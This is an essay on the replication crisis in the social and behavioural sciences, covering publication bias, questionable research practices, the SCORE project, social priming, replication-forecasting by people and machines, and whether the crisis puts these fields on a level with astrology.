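Selective publication does more harm when samples are small. *Power failure* (Button et al., 2013) estimated that the median neuroscience study had a power of about 21%. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.15, and many teams each test 100 people. About 32% of the teams will get a significant positive result, and their estimates will average about 0.26. If only those teams publish, a later team with a large sample will find about 0.15, and the effect will seem to have shrunk by about 40% even though nobody did anything wrong.

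SCORE's organisers also selected results, because they repeated only positive claims. Studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to be positive, so some decline in effect size was inevitable even if the original researchers had published everything. But the organisers excluded few results, because journals and authors had already done most of the selecting, and 90% of the published claims were positive.

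### Questionable research practices

Researchers can also produce false positives by making convenient choices during the analysis. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated this in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Their simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, test ten more people per group if the first result was not significant, adjust for sex, and drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options, the researcher found a significant result in 61% of datasets that contained no real effect, instead of the expected 5%.

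Many psychologists have admitted to choices of this kind, known as questionable research practices. For a 2012 paper, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and gave some of them an incentive to tell the truth. Among those given the incentive, the shares who said they had used each practice at least once were as follows.

| Practice | Admitted it |
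|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 67% |
| Collecting more data after checking whether the result was significant | 58% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 35% |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% |

These figures overstate how often the practices distort results. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that having done something once is very different from doing it regularly, and that some of the questions were ambiguous. A psychologist might leave out a measure simply because the equipment broke. Fiedler and Schwarz asked more precise questions in their own survey and got much lower rates.

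Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that 51% of 6,813 researchers surveyed in the Netherlands said they had frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice in the previous three years. Their list of practices was broader than John's and included some, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues, that would not in themselves create a false positive.

Fraud is a separate problem, because a fraudster invents or alters data, whereas someone who tests ten more people and stops when the result becomes significant has real data and may believe the conclusion. In the Dutch survey, about 4% of researchers admitted making up data or results at least once, and about 4% admitted falsifying them. Some fraudsters presumably lied or did not reply. But even if the true rates were several times higher, and every paper those people wrote was false, fraud would explain only a minority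 of SCORE's failures, so a failed replication is weak evidence that the original author cheated.

### Different people and places

A replication can also fail because the effect differs for the new participants. Tyner and colleagues consider a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. A team repeating it today, perhaps in another country, could use the current US president, the leader of its own country or Obama again. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original result, which the team may not know.

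The SCORE replications that found a significant result in the opposite direction are some evidence for real differences. If all the effects had been zero, chance would have produced such a result for about four papers (2.5%), but there were 16. In some of these cases the effect may have reversed in the new sample, although a flaw in either study could also produce a reversal.

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues used a similar argument in 2016 to defend psychology against the Open Science Collaboration. They found that 60% of the replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, compared with 15% when they had not. Gilbert's team concluded that many replications failed because they departed too far from the original studies. But authors who doubted their own findings might also have been less willing to endorse a plan, so the comparison could not establish why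 the replications failed.

In Many Labs 5, Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested Gilbert's explanation on ten of the findings whose authors had not endorsed the plan. Experts revised the methods, and several laboratories ran the old and new versions side by side. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old methods and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor replication methods were not the main problem, at least for these findings.

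Many Labs 2, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2018, tested whether replication results differ from place to place. Laboratories in 36 countries and territories repeated 28 psychological findings on more than 15,000 people in total, and about half the findings replicated. Effects that failed to replicate tended to fail nearly everywhere, and most of the variation between samples was in the larger effects that had replicated. Many Labs 2 suggests that the participants' culture is seldom the reason a replication fails, though it may be in a particular case.

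### Predicting which findings will fail

People can often tell in advance which findings will replicate. SCORE asked one set of forecasters to discuss claims in structured groups and another to bet on them in prediction markets. According to the Center for Open Science, the groups were right 76% of the time and the markets 78%, by their best measures. Since about half the findings replicated, guessing would have been right about half the time. Readers must therefore have much of the information needed to spot a weak finding before anyone repeats the study.

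DARPA funded SCORE largely hoping to automate these judgements. Three teams built systems to predict replication, including a prediction market whose traders were computer programs. None consistently predicted which claims would replicate, although earlier studies had reported better results from machines. The programme began in 2019, and AI models have improved so much since then that a new attempt might well succeed.

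## Whether the replication crisis puts science on a level with astrology

Some people argue that the replication crisis puts whole sciences on a level with astrology, rather than only showing that they need better methods.

1. Defenders of science said that replication separates it from astrology.
2. In the social sciences about half of the tested findings fail to replicate, and in some laboratory biology most of them do.
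3. Scientists had believed those findings for years, and had taught them and built on them.

The conclusion is that these fields lack the mark of a science, so an outsider has no more reason to trust a psychologist than an astrologer.

The argument challenges the signs people use to judge whether a scientific finding is true, which goes further than complaining that scientists make mistakes. It doesn't require astrology to be true. An outsider reading about a social psychology finding in 2005 could see that the researchers had doctorates, reviewers had approved the paper, the result was statistically significant and colleagues cited it. The findings that later failed to replicate had all these signs too. If false findings had them as often as true ones, the signs were no better evidence of truth than an astrologer's training and confidence.

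### What a field with no real effects would look like

Suppose every effect that social scientists study is zero, as many sceptics think every effect in astrology is. Replications would then be significant only by chance, and equally often in either direction. About 2.5% would be significant in the original pattern and 2.5% in the opposing one, or about four papers each among SCORE's 164. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports about 81 in the original pattern and 16 in the opposing one. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split this favourable to the original studies would happen less than once in 100 billion tries. SCORE's decision to repeat only positive claims cannot explain the imbalance, because that selection affected the old data and the replications used new data.

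The 16 opposing results need an explanation too, and chance alone is not enough. Chance would produce that many about once in 230,000 tries if every effect were zero. It would do so even less often if some effects were real, because a real effect seldom gives a significant result in the wrong direction.

Some effects may differ between places or times. People who trust their government might vote more in one country and less in another, depending on who is in power. Flaws in a study can also reverse its result. In a survey of many thousands of people, almost any two things are slightly related for some reason, such as age or income, and the sample is large enough to make the relation statistically significant. A researcher with a wrong theory could then find support for it in one survey and the opposite relation in the next.

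Whatever causes the reversals should also make some replications agree with the original by luck. If it is as likely to push a replication towards the original result as away from it, about 16 of the 81 successes are due to luck. That leaves 65 papers, or 40%, still far more than the 2.5% expected in a field with no real effects.

This comparison cannot rule out a flaw shared by the original study and its replication, since it would push both results the same way. Replications of Bem's precognition experiments also leaned towards the original result for a while. The imbalance is strong evidence that social scientists often find real patterns in their data, but weaker evidence that they explain those patterns correctly.

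### Social priming

An average for a whole field can hide a topic in which hardly any effects are real. Social priming is the idea that small cues change people's behaviour without their noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. These students then walked more slowly down a corridor than students who had seen neutral words. Bargh's team ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found the same effect both times.

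Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect fast walking. The effect appeared only with the experimenters who expected slow walking.

In 2022 Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of social priming findings. When the team included one of the original authors, 12 of 18 replications succeeded. When it didn't, none of 52 did, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. Even if none of the effects were real, about one of the 52 should have succeeded by chance. By the test that SCORE's findings pass as a group, independent research on social priming can't be distinguished from research on effects that don't exist.

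For most of the findings SCORE tested, a defender of science can fairly reply that a single new paper is only a proposal and shouldn't be compared with an established fact such as the boiling point of alcohol. That reply doesn't work for social priming, which had hundreds of supporting studies and a place in textbooks. In the bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the Nobel Prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of such results that "disbelief is not an option". In 2017 he admitted placing too much faith in studies with low statistical power.

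Governments have relied on weak findings too. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Several government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 Ariella Kristal and colleagues, working with Shu's team, found no effect in a large preregistered replication.

False findings can survive because researchers use them as models for new ones. The philosopher Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, calls this the "falsity feedback effect". His example is power posing, the claim that standing in a dominant posture makes people feel powerful and take more risks. The claim was based partly on an analogy with a finding that smiling makes things more enjoyable, which later failed to replicate. A larger study confirmed the feelings of power but not the risk-taking or the hormonal changes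 originally reported.

In physics or chemistry, later work that depends on a false finding tends to fail. In priming research, an experiment built on a false finding could still seem to work, because researchers used small samples and could choose among many measures, and journals seldom printed their null results. Something similar happened in cancer research. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, recalls Begley and Ellis's complaint that some findings Amgen could not confirm had inspired a large literature by researchers who never tried to test them.

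### Who found the mistakes

Scientists exposed these failures themselves. Psychologists organised the replications in psychology and published low success rates that embarrassed their field. Scientists can also try very hard to disprove each other's findings. Zimmer (2026) describes in *The New York Times* how the geochemist Clair Patterson announced in 1953 that the earth was 4.5 billion years old, 1.2 billion years more than earlier estimates. Patterson recalled that some of the ablest critics in the world "worked their hearts out to prove I was wrong". They did not succeed, and scientists still accept his figure.

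Criticism of this kind gives outsiders reason to trust a finding only after it has survived attempts to refute it. Outsiders who believed in social priming in 2005 were misled because critics had hardly begun trying to refute it.

They also had little encouragement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four journals, including the one that had published Bem's precognition paper, rejected the three failed replications by Ritchie, Wiseman and French as not original enough. Zimmer reports that the researcher Melanie Mitchell recently repeated an AI study, could not match its results, and had the resulting paper rejected for lack of novelty.

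Researchers often keep citing a finding after it fails to replicate. In 2022 Paul von Hippel examined citations of 98 of the psychology papers that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. Failing to replicate reduced a paper's later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with replicating successfully, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replications, so most readers of those articles would not have learned that anyone had repeated the study. Some citations of the original studies may have been critical, and researchers could have overlooked the replications because they all appeared in one long article.

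Retraction is also slow. Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang found in 2013 that 2,047 retracted biomedical articles were retracted an average of 33 months after publication. That figure leaves out bad articles that nobody has retracted. Journals don't normally retract a paper just because it fails to replicate, since its authors may have done nothing wrong. The paper on signing forms was retracted after nine years, and only because other researchers had found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

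Psychologists have corrected some of their mistakes, but slowly and often without telling the people who relied on the faulty findings. They have still done more than astrologers, who have no agreed test that could make them drop a rule.

### Evidence on the reforms

The main reforms are preregistration, larger samples and open data, and for a short time they seemed very successful. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024; first published online in November 2023) reported that four laboratories had used these practices to discover 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, and that 86% of the attempts succeeded. A news release from UC Santa Barbara, home of one of the laboratories, called this "an existence proof".

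The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024) says in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a statistics blog, that the investigation took more than seven months and began with a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. According to the retraction notice, the authors had misstated what they designed the project to test, falsely stated that they had preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title, and chosen some measures after seeing the data. The authors included Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists who had shown how easily flexible analysis produces false positives.

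A paper about preregistration broke the rules of preregistration, even though some of the world's leading experts on the subject co-wrote it. But two critics discovered this from the public record of the research plans, and the journal retracted the paper within a year. The retraction does not show that the 16 effects are false or that the reforms don't work. Even without the retraction, the project could not have shown that the reforms caused its high success rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way.

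Medicine provides better evidence. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed too, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat, but such a steep fall suggests that researchers had often been choosing whichever outcome looked best. The much lower rate of positive results in registered reports suggests the same.

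Open data makes errors in a paper's analysis easier to find, but a correctly calculated result may still hold only in one unusual sample. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, notes that SCORE's analysts reproduced the published numbers exactly for 70.5% of papers in journals with policies on sharing or checking data and code, and for 40.7% of papers in other journals. Most of the journals with such policies were in economics and political science, so part of the difference may come from the fields. Economics papers had numbers that were among the easiest to reproduce, but they also had the lowest replication rate in SCORE.

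The papers SCORE examined date from 2009 to 2018, before many of the reforms took hold. The Center for Open Science thinks newer papers might do better. A similar project on papers from the 2020s could test this.

### Predicting which findings will fail

Psychologists, unlike astrologers, have some idea which of their findings are false. SCORE's human forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time when scored by the best methods. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, which compared the forecasts with 37 replications, reports lower medians of 73% for prediction markets and 68% for discussion groups. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rank the replicated one higher about 76% of the time.

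By contrast, astrologers in the controlled tests were hardly more confident when they were right.

The forecasts also raise the awkward question of why journals published findings that many researchers would have bet against. Reviewers may look for interesting results more than likely ones, and they don't have to bet money on their judgement.

Machines have done worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes SCORE's three AI systems, which imitated human forecasts modestly well but failed to distinguish the findings that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in three rounds. Each team gave every claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored each team by the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure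 as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than bottom | – |
| Second | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| Third | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The Center for Open Science suggests that the third round was weaker because its claims came from a new project on health behaviour instead of from SCORE, fewer of them replicated, and there were only 41. All these results may also be somewhat too favourable, because they use each team's best model, which could be identified only once the outcomes were known. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone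 relies on such systems.

People and machines together may estimate replicability better than machines alone. Chakravorti (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets with both human and machine traders mostly matched or beat markets with only machines.

A forecast is still a poor substitute for a replication. In the second round, ranking in the top fifth of forecasts roughly tripled the odds that a claim would replicate, whereas a successful replication with 90% power can multiply the odds that a claim is true by 36. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, reached the same conclusion after finding a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication outcomes.

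### Bird's defence of the failures

Bird thinks many failed replications are what we should expect from good scientists in difficult fields. He imagines Professor S, who works in a new area with little theory to guide her. Only 10% of her hypotheses are true, but her experiments give the right answer 95% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. By Ioannidis's formula, about a third of her positive results will be false. People who blame her for this are ignoring the base rate, the share of all her hypotheses that are true.

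The base rate depends on where hypotheses come from. Physicists expected to find the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, because it was the last missing part of a theory that had passed many other tests. They still required a result that chance would produce only about once in 3 million tries. Doctors who tested the drug bapineuzumab on Alzheimer's patients had much weaker grounds for expecting it to work, because the drug targets plaques in the brain and researchers disagreed about whether the plaques cause the disease.

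Some psychologists have based hypotheses on little more than an analogy. One team tested whether people think more creatively when they sit outside a large box, because of the phrase "thinking outside the box". Another tested whether people behave more virtuously when they are physically higher up. This closely resembles how astrologers linked Mars to war because it is red. But the psychologists tested their analogies, and other people could repeat the tests.

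Charles Twardy, who led SCORE's prediction markets, criticizes the abstract of Bird's paper in *Misunderstanding the replication crisis* (2023). He objects that the low base rate "merely states the problem", which Ioannidis had already described. His objection is partly right, but Bird also gives a reason why physics should do better than psychology and warns against treating a failed replication as a sign of incompetence.

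Autzen also objects that Bird treats biomedical hypotheses as if they all had similar chances of being true, when those chances differ enormously. By Autzen's calculation, a positive result from a good randomised trial of a hypothesis with even odds of being true is right 94% of the time, while one from a small exploratory search through thousands of possibilities is right 0.4% of the time. Autzen adds that Bird gives too little weight to selective reporting, which many methodologists consider the main cause of the crisis.

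The base rate of 10% is the weakest part of Bird's case. With that rate and studies of 50% power, about half of published findings would replicate, much as SCORE found. But Bird takes the rate from an analysis by Valen Johnson and colleagues, who estimated it from the Open Science Collaboration's replications, and he says himself that inferring the base rate from replications would beg the question.

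Registered reports give a separate estimate of how many tested hypotheses are true. Their first hypothesis was supported 44% of the time, which, with a 5% false positive rate, requires at least 41% of the hypotheses to be true. If that is typical of psychology, positive results from honestly reported studies with 50% power would be right about 87% of the time. Registered reports may not be typical, but they suggest that hard questions alone do not explain why half the findings failed to replicate. Selective reporting probably caused many of the failures.

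Bird suggests finding better hypotheses, demanding stronger evidence, or having less confidence in new results. Professor S could reduce her share of false positives to 5% by lowering her significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0056. In a short article for the British Psychological Society, Bird adds that people who choose to have less confidence in new results will need replications more than ever, and should think less of journals that refuse to publish replications.

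### Is replication overrated?

Feest offers psychologists another defence, which is that low replication rates are unsurprising in their field. Much of their research explores effects that nobody yet understands, so they often don't know which features of an experiment matter, and a second team can easily change something important without realising it. Feest accepts that psychology has a crisis of confidence, but she thinks it comes mostly from questionable statistics, and that calling it a replication crisis gives replication too much importance.

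She is right that repeating an experiment cannot show what kind of effect it has found. SCORE makes the same point and concludes that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence".

Direct replication rules out random error, which, magnified by selective reporting, was a large part of the problem in social psychology. Researchers spent years exploring when priming is stronger or weaker before establishing that it happened at all. Effects that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2 tended to fail in nearly every laboratory, so hidden differences between experiments do not explain most failures.

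An astrologer could also use Feest's defence, saying that nobody yet understands which features of a chart matter, so failed tests are to be expected. To use this defence fairly, researchers have to say which feature they suspect caused the failure, change it, and produce the effect for someone who doubts that it exists.

### Where the contrast is strong and where it is weak

The replication crisis hardly affects the contrast between astrology and the parts of physics and chemistry that people use every day. Confidence in the boiling point of alcohol, for example, rests on many measurements rather than a single statistically significant result. The contrast is weaker at the frontier of physics, as the unconfirmed reports of Majorana quasiparticles show, but physicists can usually check a new claim against well-tested theories.

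In medicine, the reliability of a result depends on the kind of study. When researchers compared highly cited clinical studies with later evidence, most of those they could check held up, so a patient has good reason to trust a treatment that has succeeded in several large registered trials. Promising results in mice or cells are less reliable. Amgen could confirm very few of those it tried, so a patient who hears of one should not expect a cure.

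In economics, political science and most of psychology, a single published finding has about an even chance of replicating, and the effect will probably be less than half as large as reported. That is far better than astrology, where even a successful test would leave a sceptic with good reason to suspect a mistake, but such a finding is still not enough to justify a costly policy. Replication rates also vary within psychology. The Open Science Collaboration replicated about half of the cognitive psychology findings it tested, but only a quarter of those in social psychology.

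The contrast with astrology nearly disappears for social priming. Its experts had training, textbooks, agreement and hundreds of favourable results, but their belief seems to have depended very little on whether the effects were real. An outsider in 2005 could not have learned this from the researchers' credentials or confidence. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone without a stake in the idea had repeated the main experiments with a large sample and a plan fixed in advance, and hardly anyone had.
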